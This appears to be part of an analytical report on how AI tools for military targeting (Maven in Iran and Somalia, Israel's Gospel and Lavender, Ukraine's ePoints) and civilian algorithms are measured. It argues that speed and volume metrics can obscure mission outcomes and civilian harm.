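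Even then, viability would be a measure of performance, and a viable plan can still achieve nothing. The briefing for DASH 3 included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. If those probabilities were too high and the judges also relied on them, a bad plan would look sound to everyone.

Simulation could bring tests somewhat closer to measuring results. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes work at the US Army Cyber Institute on software that would let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations. Scoring a plan by its simulated outcome is better than checking only whether it is feasible, but that outcome depends on how the simulated enemy behaves.

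Writing the plan is one of the 13 decisions in the Air Force's battle-management model. If software or people got each decision right 97% of the time, and errors were independent, they would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. The Air Force has begun to test tools in combination. In May 2026 it linked three kinds, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action. As with the earlier sprints, the first public results were about speed and volume. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a battle manager says that a task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

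These sprints are experiments, and the Air Force has published no pass mark for them, but their measures can still end up in contracts. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the results go into requirements so that the military can buy "exactly what they want". Companies can respond to the measures even sooner. At a 2026 sprint with the Space Force, software showed vendors and operators "process execution metrics" after each trial, as Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This feedback is useful for improving a tool, but if it shows the seconds saved and not how the strike turned out, the tool will probably improve mostly in speed.

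### Mystic Depot

In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes the two parts of the request, a harness and benchmarks. The harness is software that connects to a model, runs tests and records the scores, including on classified networks with no outside connection. The benchmarks are the tasks and scoring rules it runs.

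The request goes well beyond speed. The announcement, which Peck quotes in Military Times, calls for testing "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Writing $H$ for the result that people achieve alone, $A$ for the AI alone and $T$ for the team, the condition is

$$T>\max(H,A).$$

This standard is demanding. If people succeed in 60% of cases, the AI in 80% and the team in 75%, the tool has helped the people, but the team still does worse than the AI alone. The published DASH 3 figures can't show whether the condition is met, because they cover plans by people and plans by machines but don't separately report plans that people wrote with a machine's help.

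Military testing has often missed this question. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that it has focused on the technology's performance and neglected how the technology fits with its operators. A headquarters that removed the person because $A$ was larger than $T$ would be making a mistake if the test gave no credit for what the person was there to do, such as protecting civilians.

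While a system is still in testing, "mission outcomes" will also have to mean simulated outcomes, because real ones can be measured only after deployment. Since the harness is meant to serve many programs, it will tend to favor measures that apply to almost any of them, such as time, error rate and workload. Programs that need a more specific measure, such as a sign that an enemy air force can no longer fly, will probably have to add it themselves.

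According to Peck, the government also wants the results to be easy for decision makers to understand and act on. A single score would be easy to read but could hide the reasons behind it, as the hamlet grades in Vietnam did.

ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks must resist gaming and adapt as models change. Keeping the questions secret helps, because a company can't train a model on tests it hasn't seen. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking this approach with an evaluation platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But secrecy only prevents models from learning the answers in advance. If a benchmark rewards the number of plans per minute, a model can score well without having seen the questions by writing many useless plans.

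Companies had until March 24 to respond. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a winner or shown a working system, so it is too early to tell whether the contractor will deliver the test of mission outcomes or only the parts that are easier to build.

### Benchmarks borrowed from elsewhere

Buyers can use benchmarks that other people have built for other purposes. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which ask a fixed set of questions. A staff officer, by contrast, works with incomplete reports against an opponent who is trying to deceive them. CSIS warns that a force could end up making "bad decisions faster".

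CSIS searched a large archive of research papers and found that the number of studies of language model benchmarks grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% of these studies concerned defense, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The search would have missed classified benchmarks, so the true share may be higher. Still, an office that wants to test a planning tool has little public work to draw on.

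CSIS proposes "uplift studies", which compare the same task with and without AI. This resembles DASH 1 and would show whether $T$ is larger than $H$. However, CSIS suggests measuring success by decision time saved, error reduction and mission reliability under uncertainty, and the first two are still measures of performance. CSIS also has an interest here, since it proposes to lead a new set of defense benchmarks.

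The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* focuses more on who runs the tests and when. It argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks and relies too much on vendor-led pilot projects. It recommends that the department run benchmarks before awarding a contract, attack the models to find weaknesses, and keep testing after deployment.

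Testing before the award gives a buyer more bargaining power, because rejecting a tool is easier before people depend on it. But testing takes time, which makes the January 2026 memo's 30-day delivery criterion harder to meet. The federation suggests adding $10 million to a $10 million testing and research budget, and notes that testing a single advanced model can cost millions. At that price, the department could not afford to run a full set of tests on every new release from every company.

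The federation also wants tests of people and AI together. It cites a Pentagon program on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots could override the software, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software alone would have missed this, but counting every override as a human error would also have been misleading, since some overrides may have been right.

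### Deciding what matters before choosing a measure

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that organizations describe how they will use a system before they choose measures. Staff first collect information from the people who will buy the system, use it or be affected by it. They then turn vague concerns into defined things to measure, and work out how the system's behavior could lead to each result. Finally, they list what evidence they need and whether a computer test can supply it or someone has to observe the system in use.

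One example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job, controlling rail operations. The vendor advertises faster and more consistent shortlists. Staff want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether they will rely on it too much, and whether frontline workers will take the blame for its mistakes.

If the company writes down each step from ranking to result, it can find a problem that a speed test would miss. Recruiters who are short of time may accept the top names, and the software may not be selecting for the ability to manage a disruption on the railway. The company therefore needs to know how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records it. It can't learn either by testing the model on old applications, because both depend on what busy people do with the list.

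The same exercise would have been useful before DASH 2. A crew might have asked how often it would reject the top recommendation, and whether it would notice if the system recommended an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Seconds per recommendation would still have been worth measuring, but the crew would have had reasons to measure other things too.

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hypothetical and that many organizations lack the skills and documents the method needs. The method also can't settle disagreements about what matters. They want to involve people who stand to lose from the choice of criteria, but while a rail company can invite applicants, a targeting staff can't invite the residents of a town it may bomb. If all the participants care most about speed, the resulting criteria could still measure only speed, however carefully they are defined.

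### The Pentagon's independent testers

People who want the tools to succeed, including vendors and the offices developing the software, run much of this testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) helps government test teams plan the testing done during development. Operational testing comes later and checks whether a system works for ordinary troops under realistic conditions. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would oversee these tests and report the results to lawmakers.

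On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. His memo cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential work beyond what the law requires. He said this work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs adequately.

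The services' own test agencies run most operational tests, so the order cut reviewers more than tests. Duplicate reviews can delay a useful system, so cutting them would save time. But the office is valuable partly because it has no stake in a program's success, and with half the staff it has to examine fewer programs or examine each less closely. An AI tool that changes every few months needs repeated review, which makes it an easy candidate to skip.

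## What are AI-supported military campaigns measured on now, and what followed?

Armed forces rarely publish their internal indicators, so the figures that commanders and officials quote in public are the best available guide to how they judge AI in a war. However, the figures they choose for speeches may not be the ones that decide budgets or promotions. For the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, the public figures mostly concern reductions in the staff needed, users gained and targets struck.

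### Maven's headcount and user figures

The claim that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000 is about the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the software was central to its targeting. In 2024 CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analyzed the system and publicized the reduction in staff.

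The claim compares headcounts from 2003 and 2022, but the two staffs did not work through the same list of targets. Some of the reduction in staff may come from better satellites, networks and weapons. The figure of 20 also leaves out people outside the targeting team, such as the engineers who maintain the software.

A headcount means little without the workload. If, to use invented numbers, the 2,000 people handled 1,000 targets a day and the 20 handled 100, each person in 2022 would have handled ten times as many targets as each person in 2003, a large gain but not a hundredfold one. Even so, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a yardstick for what similar software could do in ammunition supply and air planning.

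The number of Maven users has grown quickly. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Mazol said people sign up once they see how powerful the tool is. That may be true, but a war also started between Mazol's two counts, and the Pentagon was extending access to all its commands. Like the figures for GenAI.mil, the count doesn't separate daily users from occasional ones.

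### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The American military called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted courses of action.

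Officials and journalists have given three running totals for the strikes.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| First 38 days | about 13,000 | about 340 |

The middle figure comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic. Stanley also gave the 38-day figure, while O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the 13,000 at one month.

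If the three totals count the same thing, the pace fell to about 330 targets a day after the first day and stayed close to that. The first-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast Maven supports a campaign. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, so the figure depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready as well as on the software.

Public accounts also differ on what the AI contributed to the total. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The number of targets struck doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because it includes any targets that people would have found without it.

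Figures on quality are scarcer and older. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures cover only image recognition, which is one part of Maven, and the software has changed since. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published equivalent figures for the Iran campaign.

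### The case for speed

Commanders have reasons to value speed besides target counts. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that processes this unused information might find better targets as well as more of them.

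The best example is faster warnings to pilots. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it took for threat intelligence to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a pilot. This throughput measure is directly tied to whether the crew gets home, and the Air Force could check that link by comparing aircraft losses. The link between striking targets sooner and ending a war is usually much less direct.

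### What the campaign achieved

In *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, Sullivan (2026) reports that President Trump's war aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. Commanders talked about results as well as output. Cooper has said that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal.

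It didn't hold. Bose, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported in *Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify* that the two countries exchanged attacks for nearly two weeks in July and again in early September. In late November, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

O'Connor also reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says that only the list for the two-week campaign around the strait had run out, and that about 20% of the targets identified for Epic Fury remained. Cooper saw no purpose in continuing the smaller campaign unless the president decided to return to major combat. He also said the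 strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships.

The percentage of a target list that has been struck is a measure of performance. It can reach 80% while the enemy keeps fighting with new weapons or ones that were never on the list. *US's Own Reports Find Further Strikes on Iran Are Futile* (Zhang, 2026) described American assessments from July 2026 that doubted more bombing would help.

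Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that focusing on the number of targets struck has compromised their ability to win.

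The public statements partly support Feldstein. At a conference in September, Stanley cited the 13,000 targets and called the result "magic on the battlefield", although he also said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last. But Feldstein's criticism rests on his reading of the campaign, and he doesn't cite an order or a promotion rule that rewarded target counts. In July, Cooper recommended a halt while a fifth of the main list remained, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because a commander who cared only about the count would have had little reason to do so.

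The war could also have gone this way without any AI. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power "failed yet again" in Iran, even with AI's help. If bombing alone seldom forces a country to give in, then faster targeting only led to more bombing that wasn't working. Counting targets would have hidden that problem from leaders, but it didn't necessarily cause it.

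### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people were killed.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had once been inside the base, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016. American military databases still listed the school as a military site. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting.

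According to the same account, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and excessive reliance on AI led to the strike. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

Other reports put more weight on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's reporting that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Human error and reliance on software can both be part of the explanation, because trusting software to catch an error it wasn't designed to catch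 is itself a human mistake. The warnings may also have covered only the age of the intelligence, without showing that the building was now a school.

It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The Pentagon says Maven does not select targets and that commanders make the decisions. Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon release its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it has not done so. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

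The best evidence that speed mattered is anonymous sources' use of the word "expediency". Checking a building's current use takes time and improves neither the target count nor the minutes per target. Scale also matters, because even if planners had got 999 of every 1,000 targets right, they would have expected one error on the first day and 13 over the 38 days, none of which would have lowered the target totals.

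CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official database. The changes suggest that engineers could have built such checks earlier if someone had asked. Larry Lewis, the specialist in civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that an army that doesn't assess the effects can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

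### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tried such a check on an earlier war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when American forces introduced Maven's image recognition at a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

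| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths goes with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier rate, the extra strikes would have added about 35 deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19:

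$$\underbrace{(153-64)\times\frac{25}{64}}_{\approx 35}+\underbrace{153\times\left(\frac{79}{153}-\frac{25}{64}\right)}_{\approx 19}=54$$

The evidence for a change in risk per strike is also statistically weak. The rates correspond to about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) in one period and just over 30 of 153 (a little more than one in five) in the other. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four.

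The faster pace of strikes arithmetically accounts for much of the rise in deaths, but that doesn't rule out Maven as a cause, because the software was meant partly to find more targets and speed up strikes. If Maven caused the extra strikes, it indirectly caused some of the deaths.

Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation for the extra strikes, however. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, six months before Maven arrived, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically", and that commanders then carried out strikes they could not have made before. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders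 approve strikes.

The looser rules also applied to about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be far better, but the Pentagon classifies which strikes used it. Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased the harm.

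The count of deaths is disputed. In early 2020 Airwars estimated that American actions had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars has probably added cases since. Anyone assessing Maven in 2020 would have worked from a lower total, or from only two deaths if they relied on the military's count.

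Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, the detection would have counted as a success for the AI on a measure of vehicles detected.

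### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has also promoted its targeting software by how much it produces. In a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet, Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021, and the army attacked half of them. Kochavi was comparing a whole year with days of intense fighting, when the army had much more intelligence and more people working on it, so the more than 700-fold increase in the daily rate was not due to the software alone.

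Israeli officers have described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates how likely people are to be militants. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes a source who had worked in the army's target division. The source compared it to a factory where staff had no time to look deeply into a target, and said they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is the most direct testimony in any of the three cases that a throughput measure affected how people worked, though it comes from one anonymous person. The army said it attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or more than 400 a day.

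In Abraham's later investigation, *'Lavender'* (2024), six intelligence officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the software for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

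Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks for one person working full time. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked as militants, even by the army's own definition. The number of those the army attacked is unknown, since appearing on the list did not always lead to a strike.

One source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers. Another said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. The officers said their superiors pressed for more targets. Lowering the threshold produces more targets without any improvement in the software. If this is accurate, it closely resembles the British police case, in which complaints about lost leads brought a threshold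 back down.

The army disputes the central claim, telling The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. No outside investigator has published a review of the software, so the public can't tell how often analysts did the 20-second check instead of the examination the army describes.

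The reported results are grim, but they don't isolate the software's effect. A Guardian investigation by Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) found that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the death toll in Gaza was about 53,000. Those figures would mean that roughly 17% of the dead were fighters, though the database would miss fighters the army hadn't identified. The army called the figures incorrect.

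Changed rules are again a rival explanation. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, found that on the first day of the war the army let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. Under that rule, even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to many civilian deaths. But the rule also gave the army a use for the software's list of tens of thousands of junior militants, because it allowed officers to attack them.

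### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Ukraine has gone further than the other two countries by giving each result an explicit point value. Under the ePoints program, which began in 2024, drone units upload videos of their attacks. Staff in Kyiv check the videos and award points, which the units spend on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. Because this indicator is an official rule, outsiders can see what it rewards.

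Politico reported the early values in April 2025, and The Guardian reported a later increase that November.

| Verified result | Points |
|---|---|
| Mobile rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6, later 12 |

According to Politico, one leading unit, Magyar's Birds, had earned more than 16,000 points. A Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43 points, which took 22 confirmed kills to earn at the original rate and takes four at the latest rate. The program also awards many more points for capturing a soldier alive than for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers.

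Video proof removes one of the main faults of the Vietnam body count, since an officer can't simply invent a number over the radio. It also creates a new bias toward whatever a drone can film. A minefield that keeps a Russian unit away produces no video and earns no points, even if it protects a town. The government has since extended the program to artillery, reconnaissance and supply runs by ground robots, which suggests that officials noticed this bias.

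Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the program at the time, said that raising the value of a killed soldier from two points to six doubled the number of Russians killed in a month. If so, points are a powerful way to steer units toward the targets the government considers most urgent. But the figure presumably counts verified kills, and a higher point value also gives units more reason to film and upload kills they would have made anyway. The number of competing drone units was also growing; the Guardian reported 400, up from 95 in August 2025, and quoted 18,000 Russian casualties for September.

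Some evidence of gaming comes from soldiers who told Paul Adams of the BBC, in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (2025), that units argued over who had made a hit and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Both waste effort, even when nobody fakes a video. Nobody has published how common these behaviors are, and other soldiers told the BBC that the program motivated them and helped replace lost equipment.

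Units that score well get more drones, which, unlike medals, can help them score more. Giving more drones to crews that use them well is sensible. But a unit's score also depends on how many Russians come within range, so a skilled crew in a quiet sector could score low and have too few drones when an attack comes.

The point values could also affect the AI, even if nobody writes them into its objective function. Ukraine has long used combat video to train AI. In December 2024 Reuters described a system called OCHI that had collected two million hours of drone footage for this purpose. Footage verified for points is even more useful to a developer, because someone has already recorded what the drone hit. But units will film more attacks on targets that earn more points. Suppose two kinds of vehicle are equally common, and a unit films 900 attacks on the kind that earns 40 points and 100 on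 the kind that earns four. A model trained on those videos will probably recognize the first kind better, and drones that use the model will find more vehicles of that kind.

### Can the indicator's own effect be separated out?

In Iran, Somalia and Gaza, new software arrived along with a new war, looser rules or both. Even perfect records of civilian deaths wouldn't show how many were due to the performance indicator, because no comparable headquarters used the same software under the same rules while being judged on a different indicator.

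The effect of changing point values is easier to measure in Ukraine, because the values change on known dates while the drones and the war stay much the same from week to week. An analyst could compare a result whose value rose with one whose value didn't. Suppose verified kills double in the month after their value triples, while verified hits on trucks, whose value is unchanged, rise by 40% because more units have joined. Dividing 2 by 1.4 gives about 1.43, so the higher value would account for a rise of about 43% instead of 100%.

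Even that estimate might be too high. If crews stopped attacking trucks to hunt soldiers, the truck figure would understate the general growth, and the method would overstate the effect of the new point value. The data for such a test already exist in Kyiv, but the Ukrainian government doesn't seem to have published one. The test would also show only that points change what units attack. To find out whether those attacks help to hold the front, someone would have to compare the points with Russian advances in each sector, and account for units earning the most points where the Russians are attacking hardest.

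## What happened in civilian deployments where outcomes were checked?

Hospitals, police departments and support desks often record what happened after software gave advice, and outsiders can sometimes see those records. The table shows where an indicator entered each of five civilian deployments and what allowed someone to compare it with results.

| Software | Indicator | Where it entered | What made a check possible |
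|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that select patients for extra care | Each patient's medical spending | Training label | Access to the scores and medical records of the same patients |
| nH Predict, which estimates the length of a rehabilitation stay | Gap between actual and predicted days | Staff target, reportedly | Internal documents and a lawsuit, but no outcome study so far |
| ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots | Share of gunfire detected, seconds to alert | Contract | Emergency-call records, comparison areas and a shutdown |
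| Fin, which answers customers' questions | Conversations resolved | Price | Buyers' own reviews of conversations, and customer ratings |
| TREWS, which warns of sepsis | Time until a clinician confirms the alert | Alert screen | Hospital records of deaths |

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their software scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above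 the 55th.

The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending. This was reasonable because insurers already record spending, sicker patients usually cost more, and the program was partly meant to save money. The software didn't use race, and its predictions passed a test against actual spending. At the median score, annual spending was similar for Black patients ($5,147) and White patients ($4,995).

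At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably partly because of barriers to care and lower trust in doctors. Better predictions of spending would have reproduced this spending gap.

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. Changing the label had a smaller effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

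| Training label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all spending found in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A buyer who compared the three models by how much spending they found would have picked the one that found the least illness. Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random from those with the same scores.

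Chronic conditions are also a proxy, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same racial gap, so diagnosis alone can't explain it. Nobody measured which patients would benefit most from the program. The study assumes, as the health systems did, that the sickest would.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with spending cut this to 7,758, or by 84%, and Obermeyer and colleagues began working with the company on a future version. No public follow-up seems to show how many hospitals switched or whether their patients did better. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers to look for discrimination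 in their decision-support tools. The rule concentrates on inputs such as race and age, but the fault in this case was in what the software predicted.

Few outsiders have access to the software's scores, the label it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health all at once. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 forms in which vendors described their AI products to American local governments. The forms often lacked the detail on design and testing that buyers needed, partly because many vendors treated them as marketing. The vendor of the patient-scoring software could have honestly reported on such a form that it predicted spending accurately, and a buyer would still not have known how well the scores matched patients' health.

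### An estimate that became a quota

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a rehabilitation facility after leaving the hospital. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. The health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

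One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. Suppose the software predicts 20 days for a group of patients, half of whom need 15 days and half 25. The prediction is right on average, but staff who hold everyone to it will send half the patients home five days early and pay for five unnecessary days for the others. (If managers judged staff on their average across many patients, staff would have had more room to make exceptions.)

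The quota also distorts the data. After a year, every stay in this example would match its predicted length, so the software would seem almost perfectly accurate. Retraining the software on those records would teach it to predict the quota instead of how long patients take to recover.

The company denies that the software decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs it, told the trade publication Becker's that the software is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (repeated in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Even if this is true, the staff target could still matter, because the person making the decision can be under pressure to agree with the software's estimate.

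Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% isn't a fair estimate of the error rate for all denials. But the other denials matter more because there are far more of them. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 180 successful appeals. If only one in ten of the remaining denials were wrong, nearly 10,000 people would have lost care they were owed.

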